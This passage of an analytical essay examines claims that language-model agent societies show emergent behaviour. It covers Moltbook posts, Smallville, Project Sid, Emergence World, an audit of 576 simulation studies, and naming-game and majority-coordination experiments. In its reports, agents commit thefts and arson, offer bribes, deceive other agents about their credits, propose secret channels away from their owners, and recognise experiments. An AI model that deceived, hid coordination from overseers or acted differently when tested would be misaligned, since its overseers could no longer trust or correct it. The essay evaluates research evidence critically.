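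Stewart's finding also grew as people repeated it. The Verge's *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* cautiously reports his suggestion that people had written or at least directed some viral posts. 9to5Mac writes that he found the more widely cited posts "were fake". *The Moltbook Illusion* says he traced "several" screenshots that had fuelled headlines about AI consciousness, although Kahn describes three screenshots about private messaging. Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* quotes Stewart's own summary that "a lot of the Moltbook stuff is fake". Three screenshots chosen because they went viral are good evidence about viral screenshots but poor evidence about the other posts on the site, which few people had any reason to fake.

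Kahn suggests why agents might ask for a private channel even when no one is using them to market something. Their training text contains science fiction about scheming machines and many people asking to move a conversation to private messages. It probably also contains the coverage of Bob and Alice. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers on the 2017 experiment, called the result "an echo of an echo of an echo". If he is right, the exaggerated story about Facebook's bots has helped produce new posts that seem to confirm it.

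### What a single case can prove

This arithmetic doesn't matter if the question is only whether something can happen. One real case of agents deceiving their owners would show that agents can do so, even if finding it took a search of a million transcripts. Rare events can also be dangerous, so it would be a mistake to dismiss every striking excerpt as cherry-picked. Stewart himself told The Verge that scheming by AI is a real concern.

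A single case proves only that a behaviour can happen, provided the record is authentic and complete and nobody prompted the behaviour.

Authenticity is hard to establish, even for a verified account. Moltbook had an account called "Grok", apparently xAI's chatbot, and the real Grok's Twitter account had verified it. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that a person later admitted to arranging this with an exploit. An authentic post can also be untrue. The blogger nearly accepted one post as evidence that agents were learning from each other, but then noticed that the agent claimed it "used to spend weeks" debating software architecture, when agents of its kind had existed for only a few weeks.

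Posts don't show how the agents were prompted, so the record has to include the instructions, the memory files and the whole thread. Gibberlink's creators published the instruction, so we know their demonstration shows only that agents can switch to sound when told to, and is not evidence that agents would invent such a system.

The 2017 experiment shows that two bots trained together can drift away from English. The researchers controlled the training, knew what they had rewarded and had not asked for a new way of writing. The experiment doesn't show how often this drift happens, or that the bots wanted privacy.

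A post that proposes a secret code proves that an agent can write such a proposal, but proving that agents can coordinate in secret would require a record of them doing it. Suppose one agent, Pell, sends another, Oriel, a random ten-digit number in a private message, and Oriel, with no other access to it, uses the number to open a locked file. A guess would have a one in ten billion chance of success, so even 226,938 attempts would produce only about 0.00002 lucky guesses on average. One authentic, complete record of this would be enough to show that Pell's message had changed what Oriel could do.

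## Outcomes written into simulation prompts

Researchers who build a simulated society write every agent's prompt and can keep the complete record, so they don't have to worry about hidden owners or cropped screenshots. But the agents may just be doing what their prompts told them to do, so anyone who wants to know whether a simulation shows emergence has to read the prompts alongside the results.

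### The party in Smallville

The best-known society of language model agents is Smallville, a town that Park, Morris and colleagues built for *Generative Agents* (2023). Its 25 residents, all running on an early version of ChatGPT, woke up, went to work and talked to the neighbours they met.

The model could take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the researchers designed a scaffold to select what went into each agent's prompt. It recorded everything an agent perceived in plain sentences. Before a decision, it scored each memory for how recent it was, how important the model had rated it and how relevant it was to the situation. It scaled each score to between 0 and 1, added the three, and put the highest-scoring memories into the prompt. Two or three times a day, it also had the model draw general conclusions from recent events, such as that a student called Klaus was dedicated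 to his research. These "reflections" were stored as memories too. The scaffold also had the model plan each agent's day, first in outline and then in steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, an agent might eat lunch at noon, at half past twelve and again at one.

Isabella, who worked at the café, began with an intention to hold a Valentine's Day party there from 5 to 7 p.m. on 14 February. Over two simulated days she invited other agents. Her friend Maria helped to decorate and asked Klaus to come as her date, and five guests turned up. The paper's abstract describes all this as growing from "a single user-specified notion", but the researchers had supplied the place and the hours as well as the idea, and had put Maria's crush on Klaus in her character description. They had also written a paragraph for every agent about its job and the people it knew.

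The party itself was not emergent, because a designer put it there, but the news of it spread from agent to agent. Only Isabella knew about the party at the start, and after two days 13 agents did. Park and colleagues checked each agent's memory for the conversation in which it had heard. Knowledge of another agent's plan to run for mayor spread in the same way, from one agent to eight. The agents could only have learned this by talking to one another, so interaction had an effect.

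The evidence that the agents coordinated is weaker. Twelve agents heard about the party from Isabella or others, but seven stayed away. Three said they were busy, and four said they were interested but never planned to go. The agents were also too agreeable, which the researchers attributed to the model's training. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion, even for a Shakespeare reading, and eventually professed an interest in English literature. When such an agent accepts an invitation, we learn little about what it thinks of the host. The researchers ran the simulation only once, which took several days and cost thousands of dollars, so it is unclear how often a party would succeed.

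Smallville's reputation rests partly on its believability ratings, which measured only how believable the agents' interview answers were. One hundred people each watched a replay of one agent's life and ranked answers to questions such as "Your breakfast is burning! What would you do?" Some answers came from the full scaffold, some from versions without reflection, planning or memory, and some from crowdworkers playing the agent's part. The full scaffold ranked first, each removal made the answers less believable, and the crowdworkers ranked fourth of the five conditions.

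These removals, called ablations, applied only to the interviews, which took place after the full scaffold had run the simulation. They therefore show that memory, reflection and planning make an agent's answers more convincing, but not whether the party depended on any of them. The raters also judged individual agents, not the town as a whole. Park and colleagues were fairly modest about their agents, comparing them to animated Disney characters and saying that words like "decide" were only shorthand.

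### Roles, taxes and a religion in Minecraft

A year later, the developer Altera made larger claims. *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) placed groups of up to about a thousand agents in the video game Minecraft. It reported that the agents developed specialised roles on their own, followed and changed collective rules, and passed on culture and religion.

In the study of roles, thirty agents with identical personalities lived in the same village with a shared goal to survive and "create an efficient Minecraft Village". In each of three 20-minute runs, they soon divided into roles such as farmer, miner and guard. Much of this division came from the prompts, which told every agent to find a subgoal that served the village and to keep it unless it was already accomplished. The agents' starting memories also mentioned a pasture, a cave full of ore and some farmland. Changing the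 shared goal to a military society produced scouts and strategists, and changing it to an artistic village produced curators and collectors.

But the prompts didn't determine which agent would do which job. Each agent also received a summary of what the others were doing. When the researchers removed the module that tracked other agents, the agents tended to choose similar roles and did not keep them. This comparison supports the modest claim that the agents divided the work partly by taking account of one another.

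The study of rules involved 25 taxpayers, three campaigners for or against taxation, and a constitution that set a tax of 20% of each agent's possessions. Halfway through, the taxpayers voted on amendments. In one run with anti-tax campaigners, the new constitution lowered the rate to 5–10%, and average payments fell from 20% to 9%. The 5–10% range was in an anti-tax campaigner's prompt before the simulation began, as the appendix shows: "You think 20% is incredibly high and that it should be around 5-10%".

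The figure did have to pass a vote, but the campaigners could submit their own views to the agent that drafted the amendments, so it could have reached the ballot without their persuading any taxpayers. In control runs with a frozen constitution, payments stayed the same despite the campaigning. The agents seem to have paid whatever rate the constitution in their prompts required, and the campaigners affected payments by getting that text changed.

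The study of religion used one run with 500 agents. Twenty of them were priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster, and their prompts described them as determined to spread the faith. Ahn and colleagues counted any other agent as a direct convert once it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert once it said "pasta" or "spaghetti". An agent that said "Please stop telling me about the Spaghetti Monster" would count as a convert. The number of converts also could not fall, because the scheme had no way to record a loss of faith. The steady growth the researchers reported shows that the vocabulary spread, much as news of Isabella's party did, but it isn't evidence that any agent adopted a religion.

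The researchers disclosed that they had introduced Pastafarianism deliberately. They also conceded that agents built on models trained on human knowledge cannot show how democracy or money might emerge from nothing.

### Crime in Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a much longer simulation by the company Emergence AI. Five towns of ten agents each ran for 15 days with the same roles, rules and starting conditions. In each of four towns, all the agents ran on a single model, and the fifth town had a mixture of models. Crimes were punches, thefts and arson. The paper's text gives no crime total for the Grok and Gemini towns, so the table uses the figures reported by Fortune (2026) for Grok and by Heise's *Research simulation* for Gemini.

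| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few |

The Grok town, which died out within four days, attracted the most attention. *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, contrasts it with Claude and Gemini, which supposedly "maintained order". But Gemini's agents all survived despite committing about 46 crimes a day (683 over 15 days), the same rate as Grok's (183 over four). An agent in this simulation could die only by running out of energy or by a vote of the others, so crime can't have killed Grok's agents directly, though theft may have left some without the credits they needed to recharge.

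Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* covers a simulation whose prompts suggest a simpler explanation for the agents' crimes than the one the researchers gave, that the agents had time to evolve distinct personalities. Every agent had an "influence" score that fell over time, and its prompt listed ways to restore it, such as writing good blog posts, winning votes, or asserting "social dominance through physical interactions (punch, intimidate, kiss, flirt, hug)". The next sentence warned that violence was criminal. The prompt also gave the command for stealing credits, while calling theft illegal and risky, and warned in capital letters that an agent without energy would die. Some roles also encouraged misconduct. The "conflict mediator" was told to "manufacture productive conflict", through physical confrontation if necessary, and the intelligence specialist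 was told to "take what you can".

The prompts can't be the whole explanation either, because Claude's agents had the same prompts and committed no crimes. The prompts made crime an option, but whether agents chose it varied by model. The role descriptions also didn't determine which agents became violent. In the mixed town, the conflict mediator ran on Gemini and committed three crimes. Two other Gemini agents, whose roles did not mention violence, committed 216 of the town's 237 crimes.

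The differences between towns could therefore come from the models themselves and appear even if each agent lived alone. The mixed town comes closer to testing how agents affect each other. Grok's agents committed crimes in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one, while Claude's rate rose from zero to 0.04%. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift" and conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population around it. But Grok's agents filled all ten roles in their own town and only three in the mixed one, so their roles changed as well as their neighbours. Claude's increase consists of three crimes in 8,168 actions, all by one agent whose role was to take risks that others avoid. The company ran each set-up several times but reports figures from only one "representative" run of each. It presents these observations as illustrations and does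 not claim to have shown causes.

The researchers were also impressed by two Claude agents in the mixed town, whose work they describe as a "self-organized" research programme. One of them, Lovely, published a statistical analysis of other agents' behaviour that cited earlier papers written in the town, including one by the other Claude agent, Kade. Lovely also built a brick monument to agents that had died. Nobody told the two to cite each other, but both were doing jobs assigned in their prompts, perhaps unusually well. The prompts described scientific exploration as "the richest calling" and included instructions for Lovely to preserve the town's history and create rituals, and for Kade to bet on predictions and blog about the results.

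For anyone reading transcripts, the most useful part of the study is its check of the agents' words against records. A language model searched the agents' actions for signs of deception, and the researchers compared what it flagged with the logs of credits and votes. The logs supported only 12 of 28 flags in the mixed town and 5 of 16 in Gemini's town. Some of the unsupported flags were for true statements about real thefts. Grok's agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes, but the researchers could confirm only two completed vote trades and no completed bribes across all five towns. Someone who read only the conversations would have concluded that Grok's town was thoroughly corrupt.

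The records also showed problems that the crime figures did not include. Claude's town had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions (18), mostly by agents that begged for credits while claiming to have none. In the mixed town, agents spent days preparing to welcome a new resident called Lux. The town hall marked the proposal to create Lux as implemented, and two agents published a welcome letter, but Lux never appeared.

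### An audit of 576 studies

These three simulations are famous, and less famous ones might have better designs. The September version of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audits 576 studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. PIMMUR is an acronym for six criteria. The percentages in the table leave out studies with missing information.

| Criterion | What it requires | Studies that met it |
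|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values, personality or role | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, and not just to statistics from the researcher | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep information from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt does not push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Models cannot tell which experiment they are in | 37.7% |
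| Realism | Researchers compare the results with evidence about people | 36.1% |

Of the 576 studies, 91.1% failed at least one criterion and only 14 met all six. The last three criteria account for most of the failures. If these three were independent, only about 6% of studies would meet all of them (0.467 × 0.377 × 0.361).

To assess minimal control, the auditors gave six language models from 2026 each study's prompts and aim, and asked whether anything in the prompts could steer agents towards the behaviour under study. On average, the models flagged 50.6% of the prompts. To assess unawareness, the auditors asked the same models to infer the experiment from its instructions, and the models succeeded 65.2% of the time. They did best on classic games about cooperation and bargaining, which textbooks describe at length. An agent that recognises such an experiment may produce the textbook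 result because that result was in its training data. The same concern underlies a dispute about data leakage in experiments on naming conventions.

The auditors then repeated five published experiments and changed the features that broke their criteria.

| Experiment | Main change | Original design | Revised design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | 56% of agents believed the news at the end | 33% |
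| Social balance | Agents talked instead of being told who liked whom | 61% of outcomes balanced | 34% |
| Telephone game | Removed an instruction to pass messages on accurately | Meaning lasted longer | Meaning decayed faster |
| Herd effect | Agents heard peers' opinions in conversation instead of as totals | More switching to the peers' answer | Less switching |
| Network growth | Agents chatted instead of seeing how many friends others had | A few agents collected many links | Same pattern |

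The fake-news result is the easiest to interpret because only one instruction changed. The original prompt told agents that humans often show confirmation bias and that they should do the same, and the agents repeated this in their reasoning. When that instruction was removed, more agents said they wanted independent verification. But a third of them still believed the news at the end, so the instruction explains only part of the original result.

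Social balance is the theory that people try to make their relationships consistent, for instance by befriending an enemy's enemy. In the original design, agents often mentioned the theory by name when explaining their choices. In the revised design, an agent whose two friends were enemies usually commented on the awkwardness and stayed friends with both. The auditors attribute much of the difference to agents no longer recognising the experiment. But the revised agents also had to work out from conversation who disliked whom, so they had less of the information needed to balance their relationships. The auditors also changed the measurement from a direct choice between positive and negative to software that rated the sentiment of an agent's description. Either the reduced information or the new measurement could have lowered the number of balanced outcomes.

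In the telephone game, the auditors found no statistically significant difference between agents given no instruction about accuracy and agents told to be as inaccurate as possible (p = 0.079). The result was close to the significance threshold, so it doesn't show that the two groups behaved alike.

*The PIMMUR Principles* states in its abstract that reported phenomena "often vanish or reverse" under the six criteria, which slightly overstates the results for these five studies. Four effects became weaker, and the herd effect disappeared in some configurations. The fake-news and social-balance results come closest to a reversal, because the reported outcome went from a majority to a minority in both. The network result held up under a more demanding test, which makes the original finding more credible. The auditors chose the five studies because each broke a criterion and had released its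 code, so their results can't be used to estimate how many of the other 571 would fail in the same way.

### How far to trust the audit

The audit has its own weaknesses, starting with its judges. On minimal control, Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 73% of studies and GPT-5.6 passed 28%, so the 50.6% figure is an average over models that disagreed widely. The auditors also compared the models' verdicts with human verdicts on 33 simulations and found an average Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They noticed that the models tended to treat ordinary personality descriptions as steering. A study failed if the six models split three to three.

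The test of unawareness shows that a model can identify an experiment when asked, but an agent may never do so unprompted during a simulation. The judges were also newer than the models used in many of the audited studies. A 2023 experiment could therefore fail because a model released in 2026 recognises it, even if the original agents did not. The test is more relevant to anyone planning to repeat the experiment with current models.

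Models recognised 50.8% of experiments in an earlier pilot and 65.2% in the full audit, and the auditors argue from this that the problem is growing. They may be right, but the pilot covered 39 papers and used older models, so the two figures differ in both the experiments and the models tested.

Missing data, by contrast, tends to raise the pass rates. Some papers printed only part of their prompts, and some links to code led to empty repositories. The auditors left these gaps out of their percentages and regard the pass rates as upper bounds, because they reasonably assume that researchers who don't report a safeguard usually didn't have one. For minimal control, though, the judges were too strict about personality descriptions, which could cancel out some of that effect.

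The studies are still weak as a group. Even the most lenient judge flagged more than a quarter of the prompts, and nearly two-thirds of the studies with enough information made no comparison with evidence about people.

### The case against and the case for

Larooij and Törnberg questioned whether language models had solved the old problems of agent-based modelling, which studies societies by simulating individuals. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument that language models may make simulated people more realistic but also add uncertainty. Nobody can fully inspect how a model reaches a decision, its training introduces cultural biases, and small changes in wording can alter the result.

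Ye and colleagues tested the last of these points with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each of ten rounds, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Every version of the persona described a strategic player who wanted to maximise its payoff. Only the layout varied, from prose to a bulleted list or a table. Changing the layout shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points, while the same change shifted another model's rate by only one.

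A prompt can determine an outcome without stating it, in a way that a careful reader wouldn't notice. This is a harder problem than the one the PIMMUR judges looked for. Ye and colleagues call the result a "butterfly effect", in which small differences grow as agents interact. Some of the shift may not depend on interaction, since a model can respond differently to its own persona before it exchanges any messages. Ye and colleagues recommend a modest check for a simulation that only suggests hypotheses, more checking for one that claims to explain a social mechanism, and the most for one that informs policy.

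Defenders of simulations accept much of this. Anthis and colleagues called them "a promising research method" in the title of a 2025 position paper, but the PIMMUR auditors cite the same paper on the uncertain validity of current studies. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, argue that critics and enthusiasts are both wrong to ask for an accurate copy of society. Schelling's model of segregation did not copy a real city, but it was useful because it showed how a simple preference could divide one. Other researchers have reproduced segregation with language model agents that were all rather alike. So a simulation can reveal something about groups even if its individual agents are crude.

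They think the main limitation is that language models tend to act like an average person. Most of the 21 studies they reviewed compared the agents with real data, but fewer than half checked whether the agents varied as much as people do. Where researchers did check, the agents usually varied less.

In the threshold models that Wu and colleagues cite, variety can matter more than the average. Suppose ten members of Pell's board each start citing sources once enough others do. The number of others each member needs to see, their threshold, is zero for the first member, one for the second, and so on up to nine. The first member starts, which prompts the second, and eventually all ten cite sources. The average threshold is 4.5, but if every member had that threshold, nobody would start. A simulation could therefore get the average person right and the group completely wrong. Wu and colleagues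 conclude that where agents vary too little, researchers should claim only broad group-level patterns.

### Resembling people and interacting with one another

Most of this argument is about whether agents resemble people, which is a separate question from whether their interactions are worth studying in themselves. The PIMMUR auditors say their criteria don't apply to research on machine groups that need not mirror any human one. Ten copies of one model are a poor substitute for ten people, but many real groups of agents run on copies of one model, so a study of those groups ought to use copies and doesn't need human data for comparison.

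Smallville mostly addresses the first question, since its designers wanted believable stand-ins for people. Emergence World addresses the second, because the company wants to know how agents will behave when businesses leave them running for weeks. Project Sid makes claims of both kinds. Its spaghetti vocabulary did spread among agents, regardless of what that implies about human religion.

An agent that realises it is in a test may behave differently in real work, and a result that researchers wrote into the prompt is not evidence of emergence in any kind of group. Emergence AI has said that it is releasing its prompts and logs, so other researchers could delete "punch" and "intimidate" from the list of ways to gain influence and run the towns again. If Gemini's agents still attacked one another at the same rate, the wording of that list would not explain the attacks.

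## Claims about norms and conventions

If every reply on Pell's board cited a source for a month, that would be a regularity, something the agents reliably do. It would not necessarily be a convention or a norm, because each agent might cite sources even if it were alone on the board.

### What makes a convention or a norm

The usual account of conventions comes from the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). Lewis starts from situations in which people want to match one another and can do so in more than one way, such as by all driving on the left or all driving on the right. Roughly, a regularity is a convention when nearly everyone follows it, everyone expects the others to, and everyone prefers to follow it as long as the others do. There must also be an alternative that would have worked if everyone had followed it instead, and all of this must be common knowledge in the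 group.

Suppose the agents on Pell's board find one another's sources by searching for a label. The labels "src:" and "ref:" would work equally well, as long as all the agents use the same one. If they all use "src:", you can test whether this is a convention by switching every agent but one to "ref:". If the remaining agent also switches after seeing "ref:" a few times, it had been using "src:" because the others did. If it keeps using "src:", it was probably following its instructions or its training.

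Cristina Bicchieri defines norms more strictly in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), where people follow a norm because they believe that enough others follow it, and that enough others think they should follow it too and may punish them if they don't. The second belief matters because norms often require something people would rather avoid. Few drivers are tempted to use the wrong side of the road, but an agent could save effort by answering without looking for a source. If the board had a norm against this, other agents would object, and their objections would change what the agent did next. A few breaches wouldn't disprove the norm, since Bicchieri allows that a norm can exist while people break it.

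### The naming game

The best-known evidence that agents form conventions comes from Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. They used the naming game, an existing method for studying how people and simple programs settle on a shared word.

In the main version, 24 agents run on copies of one model and choose from a pool of ten letters. Software picks two agents at random. Each receives a prompt that lists the letters in random order, explains the payoffs and shows the agent's choices, its partners' choices and the points it earned in its last five rounds. Each agent then chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, each agent gains 100 points, and if they differ, each loses 50. The software adds the round to both memories, drops anything older than five rounds and picks another pair.

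The prompt tells each agent to maximise its own points, given how the other player behaves. It describes a game of 100 rounds between "Player 1" and "Player 2" and doesn't mention that the partner keeps changing or that a group exists. The agents therefore have a reason to match their partner but no instruction to get the whole group to agree.

Ashery and colleagues also measured how one model, Llama 3.1, chose between two letters, Q and M, after various short histories. Readers can use these figures to work through a small group's choices by hand. In the table, Pell and Oriel play with two more invented agents, Sable and Wren. All four start with empty memories, so their first choices are close to a coin toss.

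| Pairing | Choices | Points for each | Most likely next choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pell Q, Oriel M | −50 | Pell M (95%), Oriel Q (99.5%) |
| 2 | Sable M, Wren M | +100 | Both M (99%) |
| 3 | Pell M, Sable M | +100 | Both M (over 99%) |
| 4 | Oriel Q, Wren M | −50 | Oriel M (85%), Wren Q (84%) |
| 5 | Oriel M, Pell M | +100 | Both probably M |

After the first pairing, Pell and Oriel each switch to the letter the other used, so they would probably fail to match again if they were paired again immediately. Instead, Pell meets Sable, which has just succeeded with M, and the two match. By the end of the fifth pairing, three agents favour M. Wren is about to try Q, but every agent it can meet will probably choose M. No agent picked M on the group's behalf or had any information that a group existed.

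### What the groups did

Groups running on each of the four models tested, three versions of Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, settled on a single letter. With one of the Llama models, groups of up to 200 agents also settled on one letter, as did groups choosing from the whole alphabet. But when A was available, the groups always settled on A, because individual agents overwhelmingly chose it before they had interacted with any others. We can learn little about interaction from this result, which resembles the river metaphors that different models produced separately.

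The team therefore looked for pairs of letters where a lone agent had no clear preference. With Q and M, agents with empty memories chose each letter about half the time, but the groups favoured M. The researchers call this collective bias. They also tested how firmly a settled group held to its letter by adding "committed" agents that always gave the other one.

| Model | Runs won by M, out of 40 | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
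|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 36 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Llama 3 agents' first choices leaned very slightly towards Q (2,565 out of 5,000), yet M won every run. The evidence for Claude is weaker, since a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. Llama 3 groups choosing between F and J settled on F in 24 out of 40 runs, and a coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time. So collective bias is well established for some models and some pairs of letters, but not for all of them.

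The measured choices show where the bias comes from. In the worked example, Oriel first played M against Q and then Q against M, and a Llama 3.1 agent with that history chose M 84.8% of the time. If the model treated the letters alike, an agent with the mirror-image history would choose Q 84.8% of the time, but it did so only 45.1% of the time. These agents are therefore unbiased only while their memories are empty, and the model's preference appears when it responds to mixed histories. The bias does need interaction, because agents in this game get their histories by meeting one another, but "unbiased agents produce a biased group" makes it sound more mysterious than it is.

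The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention varies widely. Llama 3.1 groups that started out agreeing on Q abandoned it without any committed agents, while overturning M in a Llama 2 group took a committed majority of two-thirds. Earlier experiments with people had suggested a threshold of about 25%. Each figure for the agents comes from only ten runs, or three for Llama 3.

### Two objections

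Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may not have developed anything spontaneously.

Their first objection concerns the program that ran the game. In the classic naming game, two players that match discard every other word they know, which makes later matches on the same word more likely. Barrie and Törnberg identify a line in the study's code as this rule. They argue that if the software narrows an agent's options after a success, it is trivial that the agent repeats the successful word.

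The second objection is data leakage, where a model reproduces a known result because its training data included descriptions of it. Barrie and Törnberg gave the game's description to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the set-up resembled, what the best move was after a success and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge. The later audit of simulation studies found that models can identify many other experiments. A model that has learned how such games end might be reproducing that ending, and observers could not tell from its choices whether it was.

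The original team, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). On the first point, they say that the update rule is a standard part of the naming game and that they implemented it "accordingly". Their original paper leaves this unclear, because it describes discarding words only for a simple mathematical model used for comparison, while the prompt for the language models listed every letter. They also make a stronger argument, that loyalty to a successful word can make agreement across a group harder. If Pell and Oriel settle on Q while Sable and Wren settle on M, and none of them switches, the group will stay divided.

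On the second point, they note that the models' predictions were about two players. GPT-4.1, for instance, expected "both" players to find a match and then "lock in" to it, which would leave a larger group divided in this way. The team then asked several models whether they were facing one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. They add that data leakage can't explain why agents with no initial preference produced a biased group, or why a few committed agents could overturn a settled letter.

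### What each objection explains

A later study by the same group largely answers the first objection. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) describe a memory that only adds the newest round and drops the oldest, so both words stay available throughout. They measured four models' probabilities of choosing each word in each of the 1,365 possible states of a five-round memory, then used these probabilities to simulate groups of many sizes. Nearly all the groups still reached agreement. Agreement therefore doesn't depend on a rule that discards words, though such a rule may speed it up.

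Data leakage is harder to rule out, but it threatens some findings more than others. It could well explain how each agent plays. Llama 3.1 repeated a letter after a success 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time, which is close to the textbook strategy. Nobody can tell from these choices whether the model learned the strategy from papers about coordination games, from ordinary writing about people cooperating, or from neither. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that language models work out for themselves how to coordinate, and even weaker evidence about how human conventions began. Barrie and Törnberg admit that experiments with people have a similar problem, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in such games.

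But an agent can know the strategy without knowing which letter the group will choose. Claude's groups all used the same model and prompt, yet they settled on M in 26 runs and on Q in 14, so the difference must have come from random early choices and from who met whom. The shared letter was emergent in those runs, in the sense that matters for agent groups, even if every agent had read about the naming game.

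The committed agents are weaker evidence against data leakage than the reply suggests. Ashery and colleagues argue that agents following the textbook would have kept the letter everyone was already using. But an agent that believes it has only one partner has good reason to switch when that partner starts choosing another letter. The reversals show that the agents weren't acting out a fixed script, but they could still have recognised the game.

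Collective bias is the finding that data leakage explains least well, and Flint and colleagues have since made it stronger. They ran each model on eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his", with 1,000 runs of 24 agents for each pair. Some groups strengthened a preference that individual agents already had, some developed one from nothing, and some reversed one. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", for example, but in groups of six or more they tended to settle on "gay". As far as the researchers know, nobody had seen such reversals in standard versions of the naming game, so the models are unlikely to have copied them from the literature. (It would be a mistake to read a social opinion into this result. The agents were trying to match a partner's word, and they weren't discussing anyone's sexuality.)

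Group size also affected which word the agents settled on. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" was about 60% with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with a hundred and effectively 100% with a thousand. A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but luck averages out in a large one, so the model's slight preferences determine the result. An observer who watched one large group agree might conclude that its members had persuaded one another, although almost any other group of that size would have chosen the same word.

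It is unclear whether models would coordinate as well if they had never read about coordination. Barrie and Törnberg want to see a test with a completely new game, or with a model whose training data researchers control. Researchers could train two similar models, one of them on data with everything about coordination games removed, and have both play. An easier test would keep the familiar description but make the familiar answer wrong, for instance by stating that a letter earns points for its first three matches and loses points after that. Agents that respond to the payoffs should then switch to another letter, while agents that repeat the textbook answer should keep the same one.

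Large groups of Llama agents choosing between "old" and "young", or between "less" and "more", did not reliably agree, and the researchers could explain this from the model's measured responses. This suggests that the agents were not simply reproducing the outcome they had read about, since these groups should then have agreed too.

The shared letters meet only part of Lewis's definition of a convention. The letters were interchangeable, and agents kept to one because their partners did. But the agents didn't know the group existed, so they had no expectations about it, and nothing about it was common knowledge. The letters can still fairly be called conventions in the looser sense of a shared way of acting where another would have served as well. Both sides of the dispute also use the word "norm", but it doesn't fit, because no agent could object to another's choice and the only penalty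 came from the researchers' scoring rule.

### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

In August 2026, Öz's ScienceAlert article *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* reported on groups of agents that agreed without a reward, a leader or an instruction to cooperate. The article covered a study by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia. They released it in 2024 as *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, and *Science Advances* published it in 2026 under a slightly different title.

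This experiment is even simpler than the naming game. Half the agents start with one of two arbitrary options and half with the other. The software picks an agent, shows it a list of all the other agents with their current options, and prompts it to choose which option to support. The agent has no memory and gets no reward for agreeing. The software then updates the list and picks another agent.

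With 50 agents, groups running on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached complete agreement in all 20 simulations, while groups running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For nearly every model, one formula roughly describes the chance that an agent picks the first option:

P = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

Here m is the first option's lead as a share of the group. If 30 agents out of 50 support it and 20 don't, m is 10/50, or 0.2. β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. With β at 0, an agent ignores the others and P is always 50%. With β at 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a P of about 60%. With β at 3.75, which matches GPT-4 Turbo's behaviour well, the same lead gives about 82%. Each agent that joins the majority increases the lead for the next one.

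To agree completely within a reasonable time, a group needs a β of roughly half the natural logarithm of its size, or about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also falls as the list gets longer, so each of these models has a group size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. The researchers put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo.

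The evidence at the largest group size, 1,000 agents, is thin. The preprint includes only one complete simulation at that size, run on GPT-4 Turbo. Its claim that 1,000 Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents could agree is an inference from how strongly single agents followed the majority in a list of that length. ScienceAlert's statement that Claude "could still coordinate" at that size makes the inference sound more like a direct observation.

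Interaction matters here because each choice changes the list that the next agent sees. But the agents need only a habit of picking the more popular option, which one could measure by showing a single agent a made-up list. These agents also have far more information than agents in the naming game, which see only their own past rounds. The preprint's title compares them with people by referring to Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many relationships a person can maintain. The comparison is loose because these agents have no relationships to maintain. The prompt does call the other agents "all your friends", but the most capable models behaved much the same with other wordings.

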